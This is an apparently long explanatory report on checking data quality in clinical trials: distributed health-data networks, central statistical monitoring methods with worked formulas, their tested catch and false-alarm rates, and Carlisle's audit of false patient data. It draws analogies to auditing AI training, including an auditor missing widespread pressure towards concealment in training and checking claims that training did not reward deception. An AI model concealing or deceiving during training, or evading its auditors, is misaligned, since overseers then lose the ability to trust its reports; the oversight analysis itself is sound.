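Some health researchers do without central access to individual records. In 2007, Congress told the FDA to build a system for monitoring the safety of medical products already in use. According to Brown (2016), the FDA had to be able to draw on data from 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. The resulting system, Sentinel, relies on data partners, which are organisations that already hold large collections of health records.

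The partners keep those records behind their own firewalls. A coordinating centre sends each partner the same query, and the partners run it and return the output "typically in summary form", as the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* puts it. Privacy is one reason for this design, but Brown also mentions the institutions' proprietary interests in a set of slides and remarks that they "have no interest in sharing data with each other".

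Each partner first converts its records into a common data model, a fixed set of tables and codes, so that one query works everywhere. The converted data must then pass quality checks before anyone uses them in a study, as *Transparency, reproducibility, and replicability of pharmacoepidemiology studies in a distributed network environment* (2024) explains. A basic check tests whether each column contains permitted values. Others look for contradictions between tables, such as a prescription dated after the patient's death, or for a sudden fall in monthly visits. The coordinating centre has "no access to the source data", according to a Sentinel Initiative memo, so these checks can test how well the partner converted its records but not whether the original records were correct.

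PCORnet, a US network for research on patient care, works in much the same way. Its members run a common set of checks on their own data and send the results to a coordinating centre. OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), an international research collaboration, publishes free software that runs thousands of checks on any database in its common format. OHDSI is more loosely organised, and each institution decides which studies to join and what to share.

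Summaries usually reveal large, systematic errors. If one hospital recorded blood pressure in kilopascals while the others used millimetres of mercury, its average would be about 17 instead of 130, and the centre would notice. But a summary of thousands of readings would not reveal that one patient's 148 had become 184. It also could not prove that the patients existed, or that the hospital had run the query on all its records and returned the output unaltered. The centre has to trust its partners on those points, which is easier when they have no particular stake in the answer.

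Even summaries can identify people. If a table shows one woman over 90 with a rare disease at a small hospital, her neighbours may know who she is. Networks therefore hide small counts. The US agency that runs Medicare, for example, does not allow publications based on its data to show any count from 1 to 10. Hiding one number is sometimes not enough. If a hospital reports 120 patients and says 112 had no complications, anyone can work out that 8 did, so the hospital has to hide another figure.

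Suppression can also hide a problem that is spread thinly. If 40 hospitals each suppress a count of between 1 and 10 cases of a dangerous side effect, the true total could be anywhere from 40 to 400. In AI training, an auditor who received only summaries with the small counts removed could easily miss the mild, widespread pressure towards concealment that worries Apollo Research. Merging categories before counting helps but loses detail. For some studies, Sentinel's partners have also retrieved charts, with identifying details removed, to check whether the coded diagnoses were right.

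The new annex to ICH E6(R3) limits how far a trial sponsor can rely on such assurances. When hospitals, registries or insurers own the data, the sponsor should arrange access to individual-level data and, where necessary, to the source records. Assessing the owner's systems and processes may be enough for less important data, such as those for an exploratory question. But this "may be insufficient" for data that support the main findings on safety or efficacy, and a sponsor that cannot get access should consult the regulator. This seems a sensible rule for AI auditors too. A process review might be enough for routine programming data, but to check a claim that training did not reward deception, somebody needs to examine the rewards themselves.

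### What the arrangement depends on

Divided access works in trials partly because everyone agrees on the procedure before the data exist. The investigator signs the protocol, documents every deviation from it and explains the important ones. Without a protocol, a monitor who found that a nurse had measured blood pressure after exercise could not call it a deviation.

The guideline's essential records include signed consent forms, the list linking codes to patients, monitoring reports and records of noncompliance. These records have to be kept long enough for someone to check them, and EU law requires sponsors and investigators to keep the trial's master file for at least 25 years.

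When patients join a trial, they sign a consent form that allows monitors, auditors and regulators to read their source records to verify the trial. The sponsor's agreement with the hospital provides for the same access. AI developers could write similar permission into their terms for users and their contracts with data suppliers. Permission would be much harder to obtain for data they have already collected.

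The guideline contains no legal penalties. Under it, a sponsor should consider removing a site that persistently breaks the rules, and should promptly notify the regulator if it does so. National law provides stronger powers. The FDA can inspect and copy an investigator's records, and it can bar investigators from future drug trials if they repeatedly or deliberately violate its rules or submit false data. EU countries must appoint inspectors and set their own penalties. Serious fraud can lead to prison. In 2004, a US court sentenced Anne Kirkman Campbell, a doctor in Alabama, to 57 months for fraud in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek.

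For a drug company, the more important threat is probably that a regulator will disregard a site's data or refuse to approve the drug. That gives the company a strong commercial reason to find bad sites before an inspector does. OpenAI's embedded assessors can neither compel OpenAI to open a file nor keep its model off the market.

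## How does central statistical monitoring find a bad site from the numbers alone?

In central statistical monitoring, statisticians compare a trial's sites using the coded data that the sponsor already holds, so they can find only faults that affect those data. They will not detect a missing consent form, for example.

*A statistical approach to central monitoring of data quality in clinical trials* (Venet, Doffagne and colleagues, 2012) explains that data from different sites should look similar, apart from chance and real differences between patients, because every site follows the same protocol and fills in the same forms. A site that misreads the protocol, uses a faulty instrument or invents patients produces its data differently, and the difference often shows in the figures.

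People are also bad at imitating chance. A doctor who makes up blood pressures can easily think of believable values one at a time, but will find it much harder to make 30 imaginary patients vary as much as real ones, or to keep their blood pressure, weight and age realistically related. A site that copied real patients' records, or had a computer generate realistic ones, would probably be harder to catch than one where people invented the numbers in their heads.

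### What statisticians look for

The most obvious sign of trouble is an unusual average. *Linear mixed-effects models for central statistical monitoring of multicenter clinical trials* (Desmet, Venet and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial in which patients at 12 of the 218 sites seemed to have slightly low body temperatures. Each reading was within the allowed range, so it passed the routine checks, and a monitor visiting one site could easily have missed such a small shift. The shift was detectable over many patients, and the statistical test flagged 10 of the 12 sites. All 12 were in one country, where a batch of thermometers was miscalibrated. A single extreme value usually means less, since it often comes from a typing mistake or the wrong unit.

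Statisticians also look at how much the values vary. Values from an imprecise instrument vary too much, while invented ones tend to vary too little. In a trial of an eye drug, Venet and colleagues found a site where patients' vital signs barely changed. One patient had a blood pressure of 130/80 at six visits in a row and 120/80 at the next three, and took exactly 16 breaths a minute every time. Staff had apparently copied the figures forward, perhaps because blood pressure seemed unimportant in an eye trial. A monitor who compared the forms with the charts might have found no errors.

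The last digits of measurements can reveal rounding or guesswork. If staff record a measurement to the nearest unit, each final digit from 0 to 9 should appear about 10% of the time. *Potential COVID-19 test fraud detection*, a study of testing centres, treats an excess of 0s and 5s as a sign that someone rounded the figures. For example, 25 of a site's 100 readings might end in 0, with the other nine digits sharing the remaining 75 about equally. For each digit, the statistician squares the gap between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The results add up to a chi-square statistic of 25. If all ten digits were equally likely, the probability of a result at least this extreme, called the p-value, would be about 0.003. However, nurses who read a manual blood-pressure gauge often round honestly, so comparing the site with other sites is fairer than comparing it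 with a perfect 10%.

First digits are less useful in medicine. Under Benford's law, as given in the review *Tools of the data detective*, the first digit *d* has a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. The law works best for numbers that range from tens to many thousands, and *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law* acknowledges that first-digit tests may produce more errors when the range is narrow. Nearly every adult's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures) starts with 1, so real and invented readings mostly share the same first digit. Body weights do not follow the law either, so *Assessing the reliability of self-reported weight for the management of heart failure* describes a test of last digits. In a trial where heart-failure patients reported their own weight, the researchers divided each weight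 by five and checked whether all five remainders were equally common.

Dates are easy to check. Some trials don't allow weekend visits, so a visit on a Sunday suggests either a mistake or an invented date. Someone who chose dates at random would put about two in seven on a weekend.

A combination of values can be unusual even when each value is ordinary. Suppose that height and weight have a correlation of 0.7, and that one patient is 1.5 standard deviations above average in height and 1.5 below average in weight. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.) Neither value is unusual, but few people are both that tall and that light. Statisticians can measure how unusual the combination is with the squared Mahalanobis distance, which for two standardised values *a* and *b* with correlation *r* is (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²)/(1 − *r*²). This patient's squared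 distance is 15, which only about one real patient in 1,800 would exceed if the values followed a bell curve. A patient 1.5 standard deviations above average on both measures has a squared distance of only 2.6, which about a quarter of patients would exceed.

A patient's values can also be suspicious because they are all too close to average. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, created fake patients like this, and their program flagged them for it. The program missed several other fake patients, in some cases because a site had too few of them.

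Finally, statisticians compare how often events occur at each site. Fneish, Ellenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Application of Statistical Methods for Central Statistical Monitoring*, looked at adverse events, which are unwanted medical events during treatment, in a German registry of multiple sclerosis patients. One centre reported them in 38% of its patients, while the others ranged from 0 to 24%. That centre may have had sicker patients, a looser definition or more careful staff, and the centres near zero may be worth contacting too. Similarly, a lot of missing data suggests carelessness, but a site with none at all may be filling in the gaps itself.

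### A spread that is too small

Suppose that 30 patients at one site have systolic blood pressures with a standard deviation of 8, against 15 in the trial as a whole. To test whether chance could explain this, the statistician calculates

χ² = (*n* − 1)*s*²/σ² = 29 × 8²/15² = 8.25,

where *n* is the number of patients, *s* is the site's standard deviation and σ is the trial's. If the patients were an ordinary sample from the trial, this statistic would follow a chi-square distribution with 29 degrees of freedom, whose average is 29. It would be as low as 8.25 only about once in 18,000 samples, giving a p-value of 0.000055. A statistician who would have been equally interested in too much variation should double this to 0.00011.

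This is strong evidence that something is different about the site, but weaker than the p-value suggests. The calculation assumes a bell-shaped distribution and a true standard deviation of 15 at every sound site. A clinic that enrols mostly people with mildly raised blood pressure will have a narrower range of readings than a general hospital, even if all its readings are real.

### Allowing for ordinary differences between sites

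A t-test, the standard way to compare two averages, can compare one site's average with that of all the other sites combined. But it doesn't allow for the small differences that always exist between sites, so with enough patients it will flag a site for a trivial difference. *Performance of four centralized statistical monitoring methods for early detection* (Niangoran, Journot and colleagues, 2023) found in simulations that the t-test raised too many false alarms for practical use.

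Desmet and colleagues allow for these differences with a linear mixed-effects model. The value for patient *j* at site *i* is

*y*_ij = μ + γ_i + ε_ij.

Here μ is the trial's average, γ_i is the amount by which site *i* normally differs from it, and ε_ij is the amount by which the patient differs from others at the site. The site differences have a standard deviation of σ_c and the patient differences one of σ_r. A site with *N* patients should then have an average that varies around μ with variance σ_c² + σ_r²/*N*. To judge a site, the statistician divides its distance from μ by the square root of that variance:

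*z* = (site average − μ)/√(σ_c² + σ_r²/*N*).

At the usual 5% threshold, a site is suspicious if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

In one trial, Desmet and colleagues estimated an average height of 171.35 cm, with a standard deviation of 3.55 cm between sites and 9.48 cm between patients. If we ignored the normal differences between sites, a site in that trial whose 30 patients averaged 180 cm would have a *z* of 5.0 and a p-value of less than one in a million. With those differences included, *z* is 2.2 and the p-value is about 0.03, so the site is worth checking but not alarming. Enrolling more patients reduces only the σ_r²/*N* part of the variance, so even a very large site has to differ from the average by about 7 cm before the test flags it.

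Rates need a different model, because each record either has the event or does not. The simplest choice is the binomial model, which gives every site the same underlying probability. Niangoran (2024) points out that this cannot describe the extra variation when the probability differs between sites. Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2017), in *Use of the Beta-Binomial Model for Central Statistical Monitoring*, therefore let each site have its own probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible curve covering the values from 0 to 1. If the average rate is μ, the number of events in *n* records then has variance

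*n*μ(1 − μ)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

The number ρ measures how much the sites differ, and setting it to zero gives the binomial model again. In these researchers' experience, ρ is typically between 0.01 and 0.05, but even a value this small can matter when *n* is large, because ρ is multiplied by (*n* − 1).

In one example, a 37-site trial was missing about 11% of its laboratory values. One site lacked 165 of its 866 values, when the average rate would have given about 97. Under the binomial model, the standard deviation is 9 values and the site's p-value is about 1 in 70 billion. Under the beta-binomial model, with an estimated ρ of only 0.0038, the standard deviation is 19 and the p-value is 0.0023. Both models flag the site, but a sponsor using the binomial model would probably send someone to visit it immediately, and would do the same for many sound sites.

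### Five thousand tests and one score

Running many of these tests produces many false alarms. In a trial with 50 sites and 100 tests per site, statisticians run 5,000 tests. At the 5% level, a sound site fails any given test one time in twenty, so even if every site is sound, they should expect 5,000 × 0.05 = 250 false alarms, or about five per site. If the tests were independent, more than 99% of sound sites would fail at least one, so monitors who visited every site with a failed test would visit almost every site. An auditor who compared hundreds of reinforcement learning environments on a hundred measures each would have the same problem.

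One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/5,000, or 0.00001. The site with the suspiciously small spread has a p-value of 0.00011, so it would no longer be flagged. Fneish and colleagues use a less crude correction, which accounts for the correlations created by comparing every site with the same overall average. However, it only covers comparisons of many sites on one measure, and a sponsor also has many measures.

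Another approach is to combine all of a site's p-values into one site score. Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, give a simplified formula, based on work by Trotta, Kabeya and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of atypical data in multicenter clinical trials using unsupervised statistical monitoring*. It takes a weighted geometric mean of the p-values:

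*G*_i = exp(Σ *w*_j ln *p*_ij / Σ *w*_j).

In this formula, *p*_ij is the p-value of test *j* at site *i*, and *w*_j is the test's weight. Tests that largely repeat one another get less weight, so that a single fault is not counted repeatedly.

The geometric mean is not itself a p-value. If four independent tests each give 0.05, their geometric mean is 0.05, but chance would produce a mean that low only about 0.2% of the time. Four mildly odd results are therefore much stronger evidence than one. de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, estimate this probability by resampling, which involves building many artificial results to see what chance alone produces. They then express the overall p-value, *P*, as a score:

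score = −log₁₀ *P*.

A *P* value of 0.05 gives a score of 1.3, 0.01 gives 2, and 0.001 gives 3. The four tests in the example would give about 2.6.

Averaging can hide a single serious fault. Suppose the site with the small spread had 99 other independent tests with typical results. With equal weights, its overall *P* would be about 0.2 and its score about 0.7, well below 1.3. The score works best when a fault affects many variables, as wholesale invention of data usually does. A sponsor should therefore also look at the most extreme individual results, at least for the measurements that matter most.

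De Viron and colleagues, several of whom work for the monitoring company CluePoints, ran 838 tests on each of the 60 sites in an old stroke trial, or 50,280 in total. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 2,500 failures. Combining each site's results into one score reduced these to 60 numbers, of which five exceeded 1.3. Chance would put about three of 60 sound sites above that line, so the scores of 1.46, 1.51 and 1.55 are weak evidence of a problem. The other two sites scored 4.14 and 5.0, which chance can't plausibly explain.

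To find out what is wrong at a site with a high score, the statistician has to go back to the individual tests. In another trial, Venet and colleagues already knew that staff at one site had fraudulently filled in questionnaires meant for patients, and they wanted to see whether the data would have revealed it. When they plotted the sites by their p-values, this site was the furthest from the rest, and the individual tests showed that its questionnaire answers had an unusual average and an unusual spread. A few other sites were almost as extreme, and nobody had yet found out why.

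Fraud should be among the last explanations a sponsor considers. *Central data monitoring in the multicentre randomised SafeBoosC-III trial* uses the term "suspected fabricated data" only for patterns that remain unexplained after the researchers considered clinical differences, stray errors and misunderstandings.

### What has to be true for this to work

Central statistical monitoring assumes that there are enough sites, that each site has enough patients, that the patients are comparable across sites, and that most sites are sound.

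Central monitoring works less well at small sites because chance can easily explain odd results from a handful of patients. If the site with a standard deviation of 8 had only five patients instead of 30, the p-value for its small spread would be about 0.11 instead of 0.000055. Small sites are common. In one of the trials that Desmet and colleagues used to set up their simulations of rates, the middle half of the sites had between four and nine patients each. Every site is also small at the beginning of a trial, when finding a fault would help most. Statisticians can repeat the tests as data come in, but if they loosen the threshold to catch bad small sites earlier, they will also flag more sound ones.

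The method flags honest sites when their patients are not comparable to those at other sites. In the stroke trial, the site that scored 5.0 had older and sicker patients than the other sites, which explained all of its unusual results. The fraudulent site scored only 4.14. In a heart trial, Desmet and colleagues found two sites with unusual readings of the QT interval, part of the heart's electrical cycle. Both had p-values of around one in a million, and the cause was again a difference between patients.

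Venet and colleagues say that a monitoring system must be able to adjust for known differences such as age or country, but an adjustment can also hide a real fault. The miscalibrated thermometers were all in one country, so a model with a separate average temperature for each country would have absorbed their error into that country's average.

The number of sites and the share that are sound matter for a related reason. Nobody knows in advance which sites are bad, so the statistician estimates what is normal from all of them together. Suppose that a share *w* of the sites is bad and that all the bad ones are off by the same amount, δ. They pull the overall average towards themselves by *w*δ, which leaves them only (1 − *w*)δ away from it. They also add *w*(1 − *w*)δ² to the variance. When δ is very large, this addition swamps the ordinary variation, and the bad sites have a *z* of about

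(1 − *w*)δ/√(*w*(1 − *w*)δ²) = √((1 − *w*)/*w*).

The size of the error has cancelled out. If 5% of the sites are bad, *z* approaches 4.4 and the test easily flags them. At 20% it approaches 2.0, barely over the 1.96 threshold, and at 25% it approaches 1.7, so the test will miss the bad sites however wrong they are. Desmet and colleagues put the limit at about 20.65%, where the formula gives 1.96. In a trial with four sites, a single bad one exceeds that limit. This fits the advice from de Viron and colleagues to use the method only in trials with at least five sites, where one bad site is at most 20% of the total, just under the limit.

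*Bayesian central statistical monitoring using finite mixture models in multicenter clinical trials* (Hatayama and Yasui, 2020) proposes an alternative for small trials. It fits a weighted mixture of three bell curves to the data instead of a single curve. One curve should describe the sound sites, while the other two capture data that are too high or too low. The method is Bayesian, so the statistician starts with an assumption, here that one curve has about 80% of the weight, and updates it with the data. The curve with the most weight after the update becomes the standard, and the statistician uses it to predict a range for each site's average. In an artificial example with five sites and 19 patients, the main curve received 93% of the weight. It gave a range of 4.9 to 5.9 for the fifth site, whose patients averaged 6.1, so the method flagged that site. A bad site distorts this standard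 less than it would distort a single curve, but most sites must still be sound. The range also leaves out the top and bottom 5% of predicted averages, so about one sound site in ten will fall outside it at each check. In the simulations by Niangoran and colleagues, this method raised far more false alarms than the mixed-effects model.

If every site has the same fault, none of these models will find an outlier. Venet and colleagues describe a psychiatric trial in which patients could enter the main stage only if their doctors rated them below 20 on a scale. About half were expected to qualify, but two-thirds did. The ratings just before the main stage were lower than those at the start, and Venet and colleagues concluded that doctors were rating patients too low to get them in. Comparing the two sets of ratings doesn't require any site to differ from the others. Some patients may really have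 improved in between, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the doctors.

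## How often does central monitoring catch fabricated data, and how often does it flag honest sites?

To measure how well central statistical monitoring works, researchers need a trial in which they already know which sites have bad data. Such trials are scarce because sponsors rarely publish the frauds they confirm. Some researchers therefore add false data to a genuine trial, while others use one of the few trials with a publicly documented fraud. They report a method's sensitivity, the share of bad sites it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound sites it does not flag.

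### Invented patients in a lung-disease trial

TransCelerate BioPharma, a group of drug companies that develops shared trial methods, planted fake data in a 178-site trial of 1,554 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Specialists in the disease invented data for 43 patients at seven of the sites. Statisticians then searched the vital signs, breathing tests, visit dates and adverse events for values that varied too little, repeated too often or had unusual last digits. A team that included clinicians and site monitors studied the results and wrote a rule for flagging sites.

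TransCelerate tried this on four versions of the data, which simulated trials of different sizes.

| Version | Sites flagged | Planted sites caught | Sound sites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (178 sites) | 45 | 6 of 7 | 39 |
| Study 1A (178 sites) | 28 | 5 of 7 | 23 |
| Study 2 (about 60 sites) | 19 | 5 of 7 | 14 |
| Study 2A (about 60 sites) | 11 | 3 of 7 | 8 |

In Study 1, the rule missed only one site with planted data, but it flagged 23% of the sound sites. A sponsor would have had to visit 45 sites to find six with planted data, whereas 45 sites picked at random would have included only about two. Even in the best of the four versions, only 27% of the flagged sites contained planted data, according to *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021), a review of 30 reports on deciding which sites need attention.

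The proportion of flagged sites that are fraudulent would probably be lower in practice, because fraud is likely to be rarer than seven sites in 178. If five sites in 1,000 invented data and the rule performed as it did in Study 1, it would catch about four of the five and flag about 227 of the 995 sound sites. Fewer than one flagged site in 50 would then be fraudulent. The rule may also fit this trial better than others, because the team wrote it while looking at this trial's results.

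An earlier experiment, in which doctors also helped to invent the data, had a different pattern of errors. Cragg and colleagues calculate that the method caught one of three sites with fabricated data and flagged one of 19 honest sites. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few sites.

The results also depend on what the researchers plant. *Enhancing Data Quality in Clinical Trials* describes a test of open-source software on 15 completed studies from three companies. The testers reassigned all the patients to different sites, which removed real differences between sites, and then altered the numbers at three sites by simple arithmetic. This method measures how large a shift the software can detect. But real differences between patients at different sites cause many false alarms, so the test can't show how often the software would flag honest sites in an ordinary trial.

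None of these experiments used data written by a modern language model. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that fabricated patient data can be statistically plausible and trigger no automated flag. The catch rates above may therefore be too high for a site that fabricates data with a language model.

### How much earlier could monitors have found a real fraud?

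The stroke trial whose fraudulent site scored 4.14 is a more realistic test. The trial enrolled 7,040 patients between 1989 and 1995, including 438 at that site. Most of the 438 were real stroke patients, but they never received the trial drugs. Every blood sample from the site was a mixture taken from a few people.

de Viron and colleagues obtained the database in 2020. Their analysts did not know which site was fraudulent or what it had done, and they ran a standard set of tests without choosing any to suit the case. The tests picked up the site's lack of minor adverse events and the very small variation in its patients' laboratory results, pulse and blood pressure.

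The researchers then repeated the analysis on progressively shorter versions of the data to find when the site would first have exceeded the usual threshold of 1.3.

| Data up to | Patients at the site | Score | Rank among 60 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1990 | 163 | 1.15 | 6 |
| May 1991 | 205 | 1.73 | 4 |
| February 1992 | 284 | 2.88 | 2 |
| December 1992 | 391 | 4.27 | 2 |

The trial's own staff became suspicious in June 1992, audited the site in January 1993 and confirmed the fraud in June 1993. Central monitoring could therefore have flagged the site 13 months before staff suspected it and 25 months before they confirmed the fraud. At the time it could have been flagged, the site had enrolled fewer than half of its eventual patients.

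Monitoring would probably have caught the fraud less than 13 months before the staff grew suspicious. In May 1991, when the site scored 1.73, three other sites scored higher, and about one sound site in 60 would score that high by chance. A sponsor might reasonably have waited for more data. By February 1992, four months before the staff grew suspicious, the score was much harder to dismiss. De Viron and colleagues point out that they worked with cleaned data, which may have made the fraud easier to see than it would have been at the time.

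Blinding the analysts limited the effect of CluePoints' interest in selling such monitoring, but could not prevent that interest from influencing the choice of trial. The site was also unusually large, which made it easier to detect than most.

A much simpler procedure can find the same site. In *A computationally simple central monitoring procedure, effectively applied to empirical trial data*, van den Bor, Vaessen and colleagues (2017) used only the measurements taken at the start of treatment, and flagged the site in most of their repeated runs on the accumulating data. They ask for tests on other trials with known fabrication, which are needed because both methods' success at this site is evidence from only one case.

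### A score that nobody has tested on a second fraud

In *Central statistical monitoring*, Pogue, Devereaux and colleagues (2013) studied POISE, a cardiovascular trial in which investigations had documented fabricated data at nine of 109 centres. They narrowed 52 possible warning signs from earlier work to 18 and built five risk scores from those 18.

The area under the curve for the five scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.95, so a randomly chosen fabricating centre would score higher than a randomly chosen sound one at least 90% of the time. Pogue and colleagues recommend treating a score of seven or more as high. Cragg and colleagues report that, at that threshold, two of the five scores flagged more than 80% of fabricating centres and fewer than 20% of sound ones.

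These figures come from the same nine bad centres that the researchers used to build the scores. With 52 candidate signs and so few bad centres, some signs will fit by chance, so a fair test needs a different trial. Pogue and colleagues tried their scores on another trial, HOPE, but it contained no fabricated data. One score flagged only two of HOPE's 180 centres.

That is a good false-alarm rate, but the HOPE data contained no fraud, so they could not show whether the scores catch it. A rule that never flagged anybody would have had an even lower false-alarm rate. Pogue and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for validation in a trial with fabricated data and in trials outside cardiology.

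### What inspectors found at flagged sites

A sponsor can also test the method by visiting sites in a trial that is still running. Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues (2015), in *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits*, sent a senior monitor to 12 sites with high statistical scores. For comparison, the monitor visited nine others, including low-scoring sites that local staff thought might have problems. The monitor found something wrong at 11 of the 12 flagged sites but at only two of the nine others, so the scores were better than the staff's suspicions at identifying sites with problems. Most of the faults were minor, and Cragg and colleagues counted only one flagged site with a serious problem.

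In another study covered by their review, government inspectors had visited 21 of 413 sites. The statistical method flagged 13 of the 15 sites where the inspectors had found problems. Nobody knows the true condition of the other 392 sites, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

Some tools look for only one fault, such as under-reported adverse events. *An Open-Source R Package for Detection of Adverse Events Under-Reporting* describes how three companies tested software that finds sites with suspiciously few adverse events. The software could detect such sites adequately after about 30% of the study time. But when Merck, one of the companies, checked sites with known protocol deviations involving adverse events, 30% of them had reported more events than the study average. A site with very sick patients can leave out half of their adverse events and still exceed the average. Software that looks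 for low numbers cannot flag such sites.

Cragg and colleagues, who work in university trials units, concluded that no method had yet classified sites reliably enough to justify wider adoption. Only 11 of the 30 reports gave usable information, beyond selected case studies, about which sites really had problems. Their search ended in August 2018, so it missed the reanalysis of the stroke trial, but one more successful case would hardly have changed their conclusion. They also note that a monitor's visit is an imperfect standard, so some apparent false alarms may be real faults that the monitor missed.

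### Do flagged sites get better?

de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?*, asked what happens after an alarm. They took 1,111 flagged sites from 159 trials that had used CluePoints' software, and compared each site's score when the trial's staff began to investigate with its score when they closed the case. The score fell in 83% of cases, and 64% ended below the threshold of 1.3.

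At one site in a skin-disease trial, for example, an implausibly high recovery rate came from a data-entry error, and low figures for the amount of drug dispensed came from a misunderstanding about how to report it. Staff corrected the data-entry error, and the reporting problem did not recur.

Some fall in the scores is inevitable because sites that stand out partly by chance tend to look more ordinary later, an effect known as regression to the mean. To estimate its size, the researchers analysed two older trials that had not used central monitoring. In those trials, 24 of 43 high-scoring sites (56%) improved anyway.

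The gap between 83% and 56% probably exaggerates the benefit. In the main group, staff had already dismissed the alarms they considered harmless, and the analysis excluded sites with no other alarms. The older trials had no such screening, so their 43 sites may include several with unusual patients, where there was no reason to expect scores to fall. Staff in the main group also typically closed a case once they thought they had resolved it, which favours a low final score, whereas the researchers followed the older sites to the end of the trial. The researchers urge caution because the comparison was not randomised and included only two older trials. All five are employees of CluePoints or own stock in it.

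A lower score also means only that a site's data look more like other sites' data. Retraining can cause that, but so could a dishonest site learning what the monitors look for. Because the analysis starts with sites that the software flagged, it cannot show how many bad sites the software missed.

It does include an example of false alarms. One site in a digestive disease trial set off 19 alarms, and staff immediately closed 15 of them because the site had sicker patients and its country followed slightly different rules. Staff investigated the other four, which concerned missing data and unreported adverse events, and three of those improved. The site's overall score nevertheless rose from 1.6 to 3.31.

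### What an auditor loses by seeing only summaries

In all these tests, the statisticians had a row of data for each patient, but an auditor of model training may receive only averages and totals. The best evidence on how much harder this makes it to detect false data comes from John Carlisle, an editor at the medical journal *Anaesthesia*, who checked 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. For some he had only the manuscript, with its averages and percentages, and for others he also had a spreadsheet of individual patients. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports how often he found false data in each group. The split by period follows from his counts.

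| Period | With patient data | Without patient data |
|---|---|---|
| Before the March 2019 policy change | 8 of 16 (50%) | 4 of 298 (1%) |
| After the change | 59 of 137 (43%) | 2 of 75 (3%) |
| Whole period | 67 of 153 (44%) | 6 of 373 (2%) |

"False" data include impossible values and wrong calculations as well as invented data. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were bad enough to destroy its value, whether the cause was dishonesty or incompetence. He classed 26% of the trials with patient data as zombies, and 1% of those without.

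Carlisle found patterns in the spreadsheets that averages could not reveal. In one trial that the journal had already published, he found copied blocks of data only after sorting 536 patients by age, height and weight. In another trial, a column contained repeated sequences of numbers, and the authors said a medical student had made the data up. Statistical tests of the summaries would have missed most of the trials with false data. When Carlisle tested whether each trial's treatment groups were suspiciously similar or different at the start, 84% of the trials with false data passed at the threshold he cites.

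Comparing 44% with 2% does not fairly measure what the spreadsheets added, though, because Carlisle did not request them at random. At first, he asked only for data from trials that already looked suspicious. From early 2019, the journal routinely asked authors in seven countries that submitted many trials, including China, Egypt and Japan. If the trials with spreadsheets contained more false data to begin with, the gap overstates how much the spreadsheets helped to detect it.

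Counting every submission in each period avoids much of this problem. Carlisle found false data in 4% of all submissions before the change, when he had patient data for 5% of trials, and in 29% afterwards, when he had it for 65%. The choice of which trials to ask for patient data cannot explain that rise, and researchers are unlikely to have suddenly begun submitting much worse trials. A sevenfold increase is therefore a safer estimate than the 20-fold increase from the simple comparison, though it may be too low because a third of the later trials still came without patient data.

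After the change, Carlisle had patient data for 29 trials from outside the seven countries. Twelve contained false data, which is close to the overall rate, but only one was a zombie, compared with 34 of the 108 trials from the seven countries. So the choice of countries probably inflated the figure for fatal flaws much more than the figure for false data in general.

Carlisle judged the trials alone and knew who had written them, which is harder to allow for. He admits that he was more willing to condemn a trial if its authors had submitted a zombie before, and he asks whether bias affected his figures for China and Egypt. He sometimes found false data only on a second or third reading, so even the spreadsheets did not reveal everything.

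Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, looked for other ways to recognise the 35 zombies among 209 of the later submissions. All 35 had patient data available. They tended to have fewer authors, and all came from single centres, as did most of the sound trials. No feature of the manuscripts reliably identified them. The study used the classifications from Carlisle's original investigation, so it could not find zombies that he had missed for lack of data.

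The journal later removed the selection problem by requesting data from nearly every trial it sent to reviewers. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports that the journal received data for 59 of 68 trials (87%). Bramley did not check these data for signs of fabrication, so there is still no unbiased version of Carlisle's comparison. But six trial teams reported errors in their own manuscripts after receiving the request, before anyone had examined their data. An auditor entitled to request the underlying data may therefore improve a record without reading all of it.

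### When the blood contradicted the forms

Individual records can also be false in ways that analyzing them would not prove. TOPCAT tested spironolactone, a drug for heart failure, in 1,767 patients in North and South America and 1,678 in Russia and Georgia. The trial found no clear benefit overall. But patients in the Americas had the events that the trial was meant to prevent at about four times the rate of patients in Russia and Georgia, and the drug reduced cardiovascular deaths in the Americas by 26%.

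Part of the difference had an innocent explanation, since the patients in Russia and Georgia were younger and fewer of them had diabetes. But spironolactone normally raises blood potassium, and it did so in the Americas but not significantly in Russia and Georgia, which suggests that many patients there may not have been taking it.

Researchers then tested for canrenone, which the body makes from spironolactone, in blood samples taken a year into the trial from randomly selected patients. All of these patients were supposed to be on the drug and had said they were taking it as prescribed. MDedge reports that canrenone was undetectable in 20 of 66 Russian patients (30%) but only two of 76 North American ones (3%). The reports of who took the drug were therefore often wrong, though the test covered only a small part of the trial and cannot show whether the patients skipped their pills or the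 clinics never handed them out.

Comparing sites would not have settled the matter, because almost half of the patients came from Russia and Georgia, far above the roughly 20% at which bad sites start to look normal. Chemists know what should be in the blood of someone who takes spironolactone, so the blood test did not need a majority of sound sites. It also did not depend on the clinics' records. In model training, the nearest equivalent is to examine the finished model's weights for traces of the data the developer says it used.

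## How many records must be checked against the source?

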